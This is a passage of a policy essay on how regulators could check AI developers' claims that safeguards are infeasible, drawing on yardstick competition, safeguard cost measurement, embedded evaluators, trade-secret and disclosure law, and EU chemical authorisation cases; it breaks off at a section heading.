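If one firm does what another calls infeasible, the second should have to explain the difference. Andrei Shleifer's *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985) develops the logic of such comparisons for a regulator that sets prices for similar firms, each a monopoly in its own area. If the regulator bases a firm's price on that firm's own costs, the firm has little reason to reduce them. Shleifer proposed basing the price on the average cost of the other firms, so that each firm keeps what it saves by cutting costs and bears the loss if it wastes money.

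The same idea could apply to deadlines. Suppose three AI developers must install a safeguard. Each needs six months but would like longer. The regulator can give each developer the time it asks for, or the average of the other two requests.

| Situation | Months reported by A, B and C | Deadline from a firm's own figure | Deadline from the other two firms' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three are honest | 6, 6, 6 | 6, 6, 6 | 6, 6, 6 |
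| A exaggerates | 12, 6, 6 | 12, 6, 6 | 6, 9, 9 |
| All three agree to exaggerate | 12, 12, 12 | 12, 12, 12 | 12, 12, 12 |
| C really needs nine months | 6, 6, 9 | 6, 6, 9 | 7.5, 7.5, 6 |

When A exaggerates under the second method, it gains nothing and gives each rival three extra months. It might even be tempted to report too short a time, to make its rivals rush. Where some firms have already finished, it is therefore better to use the time they actually took.

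The comparison fails if firms collude, as the third row shows. Collusion is fragile, because a firm that breaks the agreement keeps its own 12 months and takes three from each rival, but firms sometimes collude for years. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although they had the technology to do better. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel.

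AI developers may soon have more opportunity to coordinate. Amodei wants American developers to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with a waiver from competition law. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that Aidan Gomez of the AI company Cohere objected to a small group of commercially aligned companies writing the rules under such a waiver. Companies allowed to discuss which safeguards to adopt could also agree on which ones to call impossible. A waiver could require each company to send its cost estimates to the regulator separately, before the companies meet.

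The other difficulty is that firms really do differ. In the last row, C gets six months when it needs nine, while A and B get more than they need. Shleifer suggested adjusting the yardstick statistically for differences that the regulator can observe, but this requires many firms. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so the regulator would have to examine C's explanation directly. For example, it can count C's data centres if C says it has more to secure, and it should ask why C's staff can't change how they work if C says they work differently.

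The comparison also fails when no firm has adopted the measure. If a developer says it cannot build filters like those in Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, a regulator can use Anthropic's as a comparison. For SL4, the regulator would have to look outside the industry, perhaps to organisations that already guard military secrets.

### What can be measured for an AI safeguard

Altman wrote in September 2026 that safety cases and monitoring "have significant costs", according to the Los Angeles Times. He gave no figures. At least five kinds of cost are measurable, and outsiders could reproduce some of the measurements.

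| Cost | How to measure it | What an outsider could reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | Run the same requests with the safeguard on and off | The whole test, but only with access to both versions |
| Slower responses | Time the first word and the full answer | The total time, from an ordinary account; separating the safeguard's share needs both versions |
| False refusals | Count how many harmless requests the system refuses | A test on the outsider's own questions, but not on real customers' |
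| Engineering hours | Staff records and logs of code changes | Nothing independently; an auditor could check the records |
| Days of delay | Compare the actual release date with the one planned without the safeguard | The actual date; the original plan is private |

Anthropic has published figures for two of these. Its 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers* describes filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers. In Anthropic's automated tests, the filters cut the success rate of attempts to get around the model's safety training from 86% to 4.4%. They increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that a redesigned system needed about 1% more computing and refused 0.05% of real traffic. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year running the models it would filter,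 the extra cost would fall from $237 million to about $10 million.

An outsider would need a large test to confirm such a low refusal rate. If a filter wrongly refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, a test of 1,000 harmless requests has about a 61% chance of finding no refusals. The result also depends on which requests are tested, because false refusals may be concentrated among a few kinds of user. A virologist, for example, could find a system almost unusable even though its average refusal rate looks negligible.

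Engineering hours are easy to inflate because the same work may serve several purposes. If a more secure login system also saves staff time, for example, the developer would subtract that saving from the system's cost under HSE's rules.

Delay is especially easy to attribute to the wrong cause. Suppose a safeguard takes 60 days to finish after the model is otherwise ready, but the chips needed to serve customers don't arrive until day 45. The safeguard has delayed the release by 15 days, not 60. A regulator would need the whole project schedule to see this, including the parts unrelated to safety.

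### The embedded evaluators

Amodei promised on 12 September 2026 that Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, with offices, badges and laptops. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. By early December both companies had begun to do this, and Anthropic had gone further than OpenAI.

Its first partner was Accenture, a consulting company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Accenture's independence is questionable. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group.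 A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

METR is a more independent choice. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question. Other evaluators start with less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological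 weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

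Apollo's terms let OpenAI limit what Apollo can see and publish. The blogger thezvi quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo on grounds that include "technical infeasibility", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A company could therefore claim that it is infeasible to give an evaluator the evidence needed to check its claims.

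A regulator can compare OpenAI with Anthropic, which gives METR roughly the same access to internal systems as its own staff. OpenAI should therefore explain why it cannot do the same. It told NPR that there are no standards for embedded evaluations, but Anthropic also lacks those standards.

Neither company has announced that evaluators will check what safeguards cost. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list of materials from OpenAI that includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with engineers, but no budgets or schedules. An assessor with access to the monitoring systems might be able to measure how much computing they use. It would have to ask for more material to check engineering hours or days of delay.

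METR came closer to cost data in a separate study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The two organisations had begun the study before Amodei's promise. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's summary of the data it saw, which included headcount, the computing used for training, and spending over time on running AI agents. METR also conducted about 15 interviews with key staff. None of this was about safeguards, but an auditor would need the same kind of information to estimate what safeguards cost, and Anthropic was able to provide it.

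The public saw much less, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The cost of an ordinary safety filter would be less useful to a rival than those details, though a detailed budget for securing model weights might help a thief.

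METR's reviews also show why access to the underlying data matters. In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions. For the August report, METR had extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Evaluators with that much access could examine Karnofsky's claim about state-proof security in the same way, if Anthropic asked them to.

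## What may a company keep confidential?

A developer can give its cost records to a regulator without agreeing to publish them, and fear that rivals will read them is rarely a reason to withhold them from the regulator. The evidence for an infeasibility claim has three possible audiences: the regulator, outside reviewers who have agreed to confidentiality, and the public. American and European law protect commercial secrets mainly from the public. The newer rules for AI developers leave them much of the choice about what to keep confidential.

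### Three audiences

Suppose an AI developer says that a security system is too expensive and submits a supplier's quotation for $30 million. The regulator needs the exact price to check the claim, and so does an outside engineer judging whether a simpler system would work. The public could follow the dispute with less detail, such as a price range of $25 million to $40 million. But if the developer publishes nothing, a supplier who would do the work for $10 million may never hear of the claim.

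Margoni and King (2026) find this kind of separation in the EU AI Act. Developers of general-purpose models give detailed documentation to the authorities and a different set of information to the companies that build on their models. The public gets a summary of what a model was trained on. They write that "sensitive information flows to narrower audiences under confidentiality".

American chemicals law defines the middle audience in more detail. Under section 2613 of govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, EPA must show secret information to contractors who need it for their work and to state governments that have agreed to protect it. Doctors can see it if they explain in writing why they need it and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anyone who wilfully leaks it faces up to a year in prison. A regulator could let security engineers or economists see an AI developer's evidence on similar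 terms, but it would have to exclude people who also work for a rival.

### When an American agency may withhold or release

Anyone may ask a US federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. For decades, most courts required proof that release was likely to cause the company "substantial competitive harm".

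The Supreme Court rejected that test in 2019. A South Dakota newspaper, the Argus Leader, had asked how much each grocery store received in food stamps, and a grocers' trade association objected. The Justice Department's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) summarises the ruling that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and has given it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The court did not decide whether information loses its protection without such an assurance.

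Three justices wanted to keep a milder test, that release must cause "genuine harm" to the company's economic or business interests. Stephen Breyer, who wrote for them, suggested that embarrassment alone should not justify withholding information. His test now partly applies through a separate requirement. Since 2016 the Act has generally let an agency use an exemption only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects. In *Seife v FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court held that the interests Exemption 4 protects are the company's commercial or financial interests.

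An AI developer's internal cost estimates would easily count as information that it keeps private. Whether a regulator can release them could therefore depend largely on what it promised when it collected them. If it promised to keep the whole evidence file secret, perhaps to encourage cooperation, it may later be unable to release even the total estimated cost.

The regulator's promises also matter under the US Constitution, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The Supreme Court applied this rule to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data for its pesticides, and objected to a law that let the EPA publish such data or use them to assess a competitor's product. The court held that the data could be property, but that Monsanto's rights depended on the law in force when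 it submitted them.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then said | Is release a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about releasing safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | EPA would protect data that the company had marked as trade secrets | Possibly, if they were trade secrets and Monsanto had not received adequate compensation |
| From 1 October 1978 | EPA could release most safety data | No |

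Even where release was a taking, the remedy was money, so the Supreme Court overturned a lower court's order that had stopped EPA from applying the law.

The case suggests that a regulator should announce what it will publish before it accepts applications for exemptions. A developer that then applied would, like Monsanto after 1978, be submitting its data knowing the conditions and in return for permission to sell. Advance notice may not be enough when the company gets nothing in return. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, partly because the manufacturers received no special benefit in return. A regulator that only orders a developer to disclose its costs would therefore have a weaker case for publishing them than one that has granted an exemption.

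### Making firms justify secrecy

For decades before Congress rewrote the rules in 2016, chemical companies could mark information as confidential and expect EPA not to challenge the claim. In 2005, Congress's audit office reported that about 95% of notices for new chemicals contained information the company claimed was confidential.

A company must now claim secrecy when it submits the information. It must state that it has taken reasonable measures to protect the information, that no other federal law requires its release, and that rivals could not readily work it out by examining the product. It must also have a reasonable basis for believing that release would likely cause it substantial competitive harm. Most claims need supporting reasons, and a company official must certify that they are true. The regulation published by CustomsMobile calls for a specific explanation of the competitive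 harm. Under an older procedure described in EPA's *TSCA Confidential Business Information*, the company supplied a complete copy for the agency and a copy with the secrets removed for the public file.

EPA has 90 days to review nearly every claim to keep a chemical's identity secret and at least a quarter of most other claims. If it misses the deadline, the claim stands, so an understaffed regulator would grant secrecy by default. Protection generally lasts ten years, and the company can renew it by justifying the claim again.

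An AI regulator could copy most of this procedure, but its exemptions would be a poor fit for infeasibility claims. Congress excused companies from routinely justifying secrecy for manufacturing processes, sales, the names of suppliers and customers, and exact production volumes, and it exempted this information from the ten-year limit. That may be sensible for chemical safety, because the public most needs the health studies, which companies generally cannot keep secret once the chemical is on sale. For an infeasibility claim, the equivalent exemptions would cover much of the evidence the public needs, such as how the developer would build the safeguard and who would supply it.

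The law allows EPA to publish production volumes as totals for several companies or, if a total would reveal a secret, as ranges. Under the same law, if EPA bans a chemical, it presumes that information about the chemical is no longer confidential, except for information about uses it has exempted as critical. For AI safeguards, the opposite presumption would make more sense, because the public has more reason to see the evidence when a regulator excuses a developer from a safeguard than when it makes the developer comply.

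### European law

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, including source code. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing the risk of AI systems and exercising their powers. A developer might argue that a safeguard's cost is irrelevant to risk. That argument would be weak if the developer had cited the cost as its reason for accepting the risk.

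Oxford Law Blogs (2025) complains that Article 78 favours companies because they can assert secrecy with little evidence, while regulators must meet an undefined test of strict necessity before disclosing anything. The test limits what authorities may request, not what they may release. But the complaint about evidence is fair, because a regulator may well accept a bare assertion if the company doesn't have to support it. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, which explains the purpose of the rule, lists effective implementation of the Act among the interests that confidentiality should protect. A company that used secrecy to stop the authorities from checking its claims would undermine that purpose.

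Article 78 mainly covers how officials handle information. A journalist or researcher who wanted the Commission's documents would use the EU's general law on access to documents. Two rulings on medicines suggest how such a request might go. On 22 January 2020 the Court of Justice dismissed appeals by two companies that wanted to stop the European Medicines Agency from releasing their reports. The reports were PTC Therapeutics' clinical study of Translarna, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, and MSD Animal Health's toxicology studies of Bravecto, a flea and tick treatment for dogs.

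The agency had agreed to black out some details, such as batch numbers in the Translarna report. The companies wanted it to presume that the reports were confidential as a whole, but the court held that the agency did not have to. A company that objects must explain how releasing particular passages would harm its commercial interests, and the harm must be reasonably foreseeable rather than purely hypothetical. The court's adviser, Advocate General Gerard Hogan, had recommended deciding the other way.

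If the same approach applied to an AI developer's evidence file, the developer would have to object to the disclosure of each figure separately. The outcome is uncertain because the court has accepted a general presumption of confidentiality for some other files, including those from merger and cartel investigations. The Commission could argue that files from its investigations of AI developers should have the same presumption.

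### Sorting the evidence file

Most numbers in an evidence file are sensitive only when stated exactly or when a reader can combine them with other numbers.

| Evidence | Why a company might want secrecy | Who needs the exact version | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost of the safeguard | Reveals part of the company's budget | Regulator and reviewers | The total, or a range |
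| Unit cost, such as cost per thousand requests | May reveal profit margins | Regulator and reviewers | A ratio, such as the percentage of extra computing |
| Supplier prices | The supplier wants to charge other customers differently | Regulator, and reviewers with no stake in the purchase | A range of quotations without names, or their total |
| Model size | Reveals design choices and running costs | Regulator, and reviewers who need it to check a calculation | Usually nothing, since a ratio can replace it |
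| Security details | Could help a thief | A few specialists, preferably at the developer's offices | The standard the developer is aiming for, and spending by broad category |
| Alternatives considered | Reveals research plans, or embarrasses the company | Regulator and reviewers | A list of the options, with a reason for rejecting each |

The list of alternatives is probably the most useful part to publish, because outsiders can then suggest alternatives the developer missed. When deciding whether to publish it, a company may confuse embarrassment with commercial harm. For example, an engineer's note that a cheaper filter worked well but annoyed the sales team would be awkward to release, but rivals would learn little from it.

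A published cost range should be narrow enough to settle the question in dispute. Suppose a regulator excuses developers from a safeguard that costs more than $50 million. If a developer published a range of $40 million to $80 million, readers could not tell whether it qualified for the exemption. They could tell from a range of $50 million to $100 million, and an engineer who thought the job could be done for $20 million would know there was an estimate to challenge.

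A company can report a safety measure's cost as a ratio without revealing the size of its business. Anthropic, for example, published the percentage of extra computing that its filters needed but not how much it spent on computing. But two figures that are harmless separately can together reveal a third. If a filter costs 20 cents per thousand requests and adds 10% to the cost of running the model, the model itself costs $2 per thousand requests. A rival could compare that with the developer's prices and estimate its profit margin. The regulator therefore has to consider what all the information it plans to publish would reveal when combined with the company's published accounts.

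Totals work badly in a small industry. Statistical agencies have a test for this. Let T be the total for all firms, x₁ the largest firm's cost and x₂ the second largest's. The second-largest firm can subtract its own cost from the total, so it knows that the largest firm's cost is at most T − x₂. The agency publishes the total only if that estimate is too high by at least a chosen percentage, p, which requires

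T − x₁ − x₂ ≥ p × x₁

Suppose a safeguard costs three AI developers $100 million, $40 million and $5 million, for a total of $145 million. The second developer can subtract its own $40 million and learn that the largest cost is at most $105 million, only 5% above the true figure. If p is 10%, the regulator should not publish the total. If the smallest developer had spent $30 million, the same calculation would give $130 million, which is 30% too high, and the regulator could publish. With only two developers, each can work out the other's cost exactly, so the total always fails the test.

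### What AI developers may black out

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and a justification for any material change to them. A developer that relaxed a threshold because a safeguard was infeasible might have to say so publicly. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) allows developers to redact what is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws.

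The developer must describe the "character and justification" of a redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. For instance, it could say that it removed a supplier's price from a cost estimate because the price was a trade secret. A reader would then at least know that the estimate existed. But the law does not provide for routine checks of whether redactions were necessary.

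California's Office of Emergency Services receives some material confidentially, including summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office must publish anonymised, aggregated information about safety incidents each year, but it has no similar duty to publish costs.

Supplier prices are a difficult case because the secret may belong to the supplier. Martinez, in the *American University Business Law Review*, points out that SB 53 mentions only the developer's own trade secrets. A developer might argue that other laws require it to protect its suppliers' secrets too, but it is unclear what justification would be enough. A regulator could avoid some of this trouble by telling developers to warn suppliers in advance that the regulator may see their quotes.

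Illinois has added an auditor. METR, in its summary of American and European AI laws, reports that large developers there must hire one each year from 2028 to check whether they followed the required procedures. The developer must provide all the material that the auditor reasonably needs, but may insist on confidentiality agreements, limits on copying, and reading documents at its own offices. It then publishes a redacted copy of the audit report and sends that same redacted version to the state, which can request access to the full one. By default, then, the hired auditor sees more than the regulator does. (The EU's Code of Practice instead has developers send full reports to the Commission's AI Office and, where necessary, publish a redacted summary.)

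Anthropic's policy is voluntary and covers its Risk Reports. It lets more people challenge a redaction than California's law does, but it also gives the company more freedom to choose its grounds for redacting.

| | California's SB 53 | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for redaction | A fixed list | Legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy, "but not limited to" these |
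| What readers learn about a gap | Its character and justification, as far as secrecy allows | That it exists, and usually a brief reason |
| Who has the full version | The developer, for five years | At least 200 employees, and outside reviewers when there is a full review |
| Who judges the redactions | Nobody routinely | The outside reviewers |

In a full review, the reviewers say publicly whether they agree with the stated reasons for the redactions and whether the redactions reasonably balance Anthropic's interests against society's interest in transparency. They also say whether any redacted material is relevant to their disagreements with the report. The version they receive may itself have a few redactions, if Anthropic would otherwise break the law or lose its legal right to treat something as confidential. In the policy, Anthropic promises not to withhold information from them merely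 because it is sensitive.

However, a full review is required only if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the redactions would prevent a reader from meaningfully judging Anthropic's conclusions. Anthropic's board, its chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy or the Long-Term Benefit Trust decides whether the redactions are that serious. The trust can also request a review in other cases.

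Reviewers must not disclose confidential information, and the policy's examples include "proprietary details such as model architecture, cost, or size". "Cost" probably means the cost of a model, but the wording is loose enough that Anthropic could treat a safeguard's cost as confidential too. A reviewer who had seen an internal estimate for SL4 could then write that it did not support Karnofsky's claim about a long pause, and that the redaction mattered to the disagreement, but could not publish the number. Readers would have to decide whom to believe without seeing the estimate. Anthropic could fix this by stating that reviewers may publish a safeguard's cost as a range or a percentage.

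### Could published costs help rivals collude?

In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to encourage competition. Within a year, prices rose by 15–20%. The economists Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard concluded that publishing the prices had probably helped the firms coordinate, because each could now see whether its rivals were undercutting it.

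AI developers could use safety costs in a similar way. If they agreed to exaggerate how long a safeguard takes to install, each would still be tempted to break the agreement, but publishing every firm's estimate would let them see who had. Plans are riskier to publish than past spending, because a developer that knows no rival intends to install a safeguard next year has less reason to install one itself.

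For many years, the American competition authorities would not normally object to healthcare providers sharing price and cost information if an independent body collected the data, the data were more than three months old, and each published statistic combined data from at least five providers, with none contributing more than a quarter. The authorities withdrew this guidance in 2023 because they were concerned that it was too permissive. There are so few frontier AI developers that they could hardly have met these conditions.

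Disclosure can therefore help firms collude, but mainly when the figures are current and identify each firm. A year after a developer installs a safeguard, a regulator could publish what it cost, while keeping forecasts and plans confidential for longer. Outsiders could not challenge the forecasts in the meantime, so when a developer asks for an exemption, the regulator could compromise by publishing a cost range and the list of alternatives before it decides. The risk of collusion is no reason to withhold anything from the regulator, which needs separate figures from each firm to notice when they are suspiciously similar.

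### Could they help an attacker?

The security objection is stronger, because some evidence about a safeguard also reveals what the safeguard fails to stop. For example, a developer might show that SL4 would take two years by listing every system it has yet to secure, but that list would also be useful to a thief.

Secrecy is a poor substitute for security, though. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy knew how it worked, so long as the key stayed secret. By the same reasoning, a developer can usually reveal that it limits how many people can copy a model's weights, but should not reveal who those people are or which computer they use. Anthropic disclosed how many security issues it had fixed but did not describe them. Software researchers often go further and publish the details of a flaw once the vendor has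 had time to fix it, and a regulator could release some security evidence after a similar delay.

The objection also has less force when the company has already announced the weakness. Karnofsky has said publicly that Anthropic is far from being able to stop state-backed thieves. Publishing how many months each broad stage of the work would take, and how much would depend on hiring, need not tell attackers much more, although naming the unprotected systems would.

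The fear of theft, unlike the fear of collusion, can justify limits on what the regulator holds. In 2016 hackers broke into the filing system of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, and stole companies' unpublished results, which traders used to make more than $4 million. A regulator that collected every frontier developer's security plans would be an attractive target. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to limit access to reports on the internal use of models to staff who specifically need them, but this helps only if the office's computers are secure. It is safer for the regulator's specialists to read the most dangerous details at the developer's offices and take away only their conclusions, while the developer is legally required to preserve the originals.

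## How do exemption applications work for chemicals, medicines, captions and accessible products?

Firms in other industries have filed infeasibility claims with regulators for decades. In the EU, a company that wants to keep using certain dangerous chemicals must prove that it has no suitable substitute. In the United States, a drug maker can get a waiver if it has tried and failed to make a children's version of a medicine, and a television producer can get an exemption if it cannot afford captions. Under the EU's accessibility law, a firm decides for itself whether a requirement is too expensive and keeps its reasoning on file. The chemicals procedure collects by far the most evidence, but it is so slow that companies have used a carcinogen for years while waiting for a decision.

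### What a chemicals company must file

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, dates from 2006. It includes a list of especially hazardous substances, many of which cause cancer. Each substance has a set date after which nobody may use it without authorisation from the European Commission. A company that applies before an earlier deadline may keep using the substance until the Commission decides.

The application has three main parts. The chemical safety report describes how people are exposed to the substance and how the company limits that exposure. The analysis of alternatives covers other substances and technologies that might do the same job. For each, the company must consider whether switching would reduce the overall risk and be technically and economically feasible. The socio-economic analysis compares the benefits of continued use with the harm. If a suitable alternative exists but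 the company needs time to switch, it must add a substitution plan with a timetable.

Some substances have a safe level of exposure, and a company that stays below it can obtain authorisation on that ground. Many carcinogens have no known safe level, so the company must show that the benefits of using the substance outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative is available.

The first condition is often easy to meet. Suppose a plating workshop exposes 50 workers to a carcinogen, raising each worker's chance of cancer by 1 in 1,000 over the authorisation period. The expected harm is 0.05 cases, or €250,000 at €5 million per case. If closing the workshop would cost €3 million, the benefit of continuing is 12 times the harm. With figures like these, the decision depends on whether the company could use an alternative. An AI developer's comparison could be very different, because a stolen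 or misused model endangers far more people than the developer's staff.

### Who checks the application

The applicant submits a complete application for the authorities and a public version without its trade secrets. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) publishes the public version and invites comments for eight weeks, mainly on alternatives. One round closed on 8 April 2026 and included applications to use chromium trioxide and the solvent trichloroethylene. People outside the EU could also comment, according to Freyr Solutions' *ECHA opens public consultations on applications for authorisation for 7 substances*. A firm that sells a substitute therefore doesn't need to see the applicant's secrets to explain why its product works.

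Two committees of experts then examine the application. The Committee for Risk Assessment checks the exposure data and the protective measures. The Committee for Socio-economic Analysis (SEAC) checks the alternatives and the economic case. They have ten months to draft their opinions, and the applicant may comment on the drafts. The Commission then proposes a decision to a committee of national governments, and can adopt it if a qualified majority agrees.

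An authorisation has a review date. A company that wants to continue after that date must submit a new report with an updated analysis of alternatives well in advance.

### How often companies succeed

By June 2025 companies had applied for authorisation of 585 uses. According to *Authorisation and Restrictions* (Doyle, 2025), a presentation by an ECHA official, 55% of these involved chromium(VI) compounds. Nobody had applied to use 27 of the 59 listed substances. Some firms had probably switched to substitutes rather than apply, and a refusal rate would not count them. Some of the substances may also have had few European users to begin with.

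It would also miss firms that gave up partway. The Commission's list of decisions includes withdrawals and refusals, among them applications for lead chromate compounds and certain uses of chromium trioxide, according to CDX's *Regulatory News*. A copy of the list published by Certifico shows that the company Plastic Planet withdrew its application in July 2023.

Other applicants receive only part of what they request. On 20 February 2026 the Commission authorised the Portuguese company Doureca to use chromium trioxide to plate plastic for cars (European Commission, 2026). On the same day, it only partially granted an application from a Romanian firm that plates plastic parts for coffee machines and bathrooms, according to a separate notice (European Commission, 2026). Counting both decisions as grants would hide this difference.

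The campaign groups ClientEarth and ChemSec said the Commission's approach to authorising chemicals had been lenient from the start, in an open letter described in ClientEarth's *Judgment of the EU Court requires change of approach to chemical authorisation*. Both groups have an interest in stricter decisions, but the EU's courts have twice agreed with similar complaints.

### Why the courts annulled the lead chromate authorisation

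Manufacturers use lead chromate pigments to give paints and plastics a strong yellow or red colour. In November 2013 DCC Maastricht applied to sell two of these pigments for six uses. The Commission granted the application in September 2016.

Sweden challenged the decision. It argued that Sweden itself had not used such paints, according to *EU court closes door on unjustified use of dangerous chemicals* by IPEN, another campaign group.

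As a condition of the authorisation, the Commission had required the company's customers to send ECHA information on whether alternatives were suitable and available, with detailed proof that they needed the pigments, according to a summary of the European Court of Justice's *Commission v Sweden* (2021). But the Commission could grant the authorisation only if there were no alternatives, so it was asking customers for evidence it should have had before it decided.

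A lower court annulled the authorisation in March 2019. The Commission appealed, but in February 2021 the Court of Justice upheld the finding that the Commission had failed to verify that there were no alternatives for the various uses (VATupdate, *ECJ Research and Technological Development C-389/19 P*, 2021). Under the resulting rule, quoted in a note published by ECHA, an applicant "has not discharged the burden of proof" and cannot receive an authorisation if uncertainty remains about whether alternatives are available.

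ClientEarth's *The European Court annulled an authorisation* explains that this rule also prevents the Commission from leaving doubts about alternatives for the company to resolve in a later review report. The Commission may reject an unsatisfactory SEAC opinion, so it cannot excuse a weak decision by saying that its experts approved the evidence.

The ruling distinguished between whether a suitable alternative is available in general and whether the applicant can use it. If the alternative works for others but not for the applicant, SEAC must examine the applicant's substitution plan. ClientEarth's *Translating the judgment on lead chromate authorisation into action* (2019) adds that the plan needs a calendar of actions and cannot be based only on the company's own view. Under this approach, an AI developer whose rival already has a safeguard would have to say when it would have the safeguard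 too.

### Why the court annulled the chromium trioxide authorisation

Chromium trioxide gives metal a hard coating that resists wear and corrosion, but it can cause lung cancer. A group of suppliers applied in 2015 on behalf of many companies that used it, and the Commission authorised several uses in December 2020. The European Parliament sued, and on 20 April 2023 the Court of Justice annulled the authorisation for three broad uses: functional chrome plating, surface treatment in aerospace, and surface treatment in a range of other industries.

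According to the trade association BIVDA, the two reasons were that the risk assessment did not meet the law's requirements and that the Commission could not conclude that no suitable alternatives existed.

According to the European Commission's *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21* (2025), applicants must now describe each use in enough detail for a meaningful analysis of alternatives. They may group similar products, but phrases such as "various items" are too vague. The detail matters because a coating that fails on an aircraft's landing gear might work well on a door handle.

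Applicants must also justify the performance they need. A company that rejects a substitute because it is less durable than chromium trioxide has to show why its product needs that much durability. Under a similar rule, an AI developer that rejected a filter because it made answers slower would have to show how fast the answers need to be.

Applicants who argue that their customers would refuse a different coating now need substantial evidence that they could not accommodate the loss of performance, despite trying to explain to customers why the change was necessary. AI developers may make a similar argument about customers who dislike having harmless requests refused. Lost contracts would support this argument, but only if the developer had offered those customers a workable version of the safeguard.

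Exposure measurements must represent all the sites an application covers. If a company has no measurements for a site, it must show that conditions and protective measures there are similar enough to those at the sites it did measure.

The Commission says that any remaining uncertainty about alternatives must be negligible, which is much stricter than the British balance of probabilities. In the earlier example of a firm looking for a practicable method, a search with an 80% chance of finding one met the British standard. If "negligible" means 5%, the search would need about a 98% chance. Few companies could honestly claim to have searched that thoroughly, especially in a new field.

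### What happened after the annulment

The court kept the chromium trioxide authorisation in force for up to a year so that the Commission could replace it. The Commission missed the deadline of 20 April 2024 and had still not made a new decision more than a year later.

The companies could keep using the chemical until the Commission decided, because they were covered by an application made before the original deadline. Parliament had won its case because the evidence was inadequate, but the annulment also ended the authorisation's protective conditions and monitoring duties, so workers temporarily lost some of their legal protection. The Commission notes that in a previous case the company voluntarily kept meeting at least some of the conditions.

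The judgment also affected 12 pending applications. The Commission found their analyses of alternatives incomplete, mostly because the applicants had not properly justified the functions and performance they needed. It asked the applicants for more information, which SEAC then had to assess. The Commission also admitted to "considerable delays" because it had received far more applications than it could handle.

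Narrower applications sometimes fared better. Parliament had not challenged the use of chromium trioxide to treat tin-plated steel. Companies that had relied on the group authorisation for that use applied for and obtained individual authorisations before the group one expired. A joint application saves money when the applicants are alike, but authorities can learn less from one that covers dissimilar companies.

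### Replacing applications with a general rule

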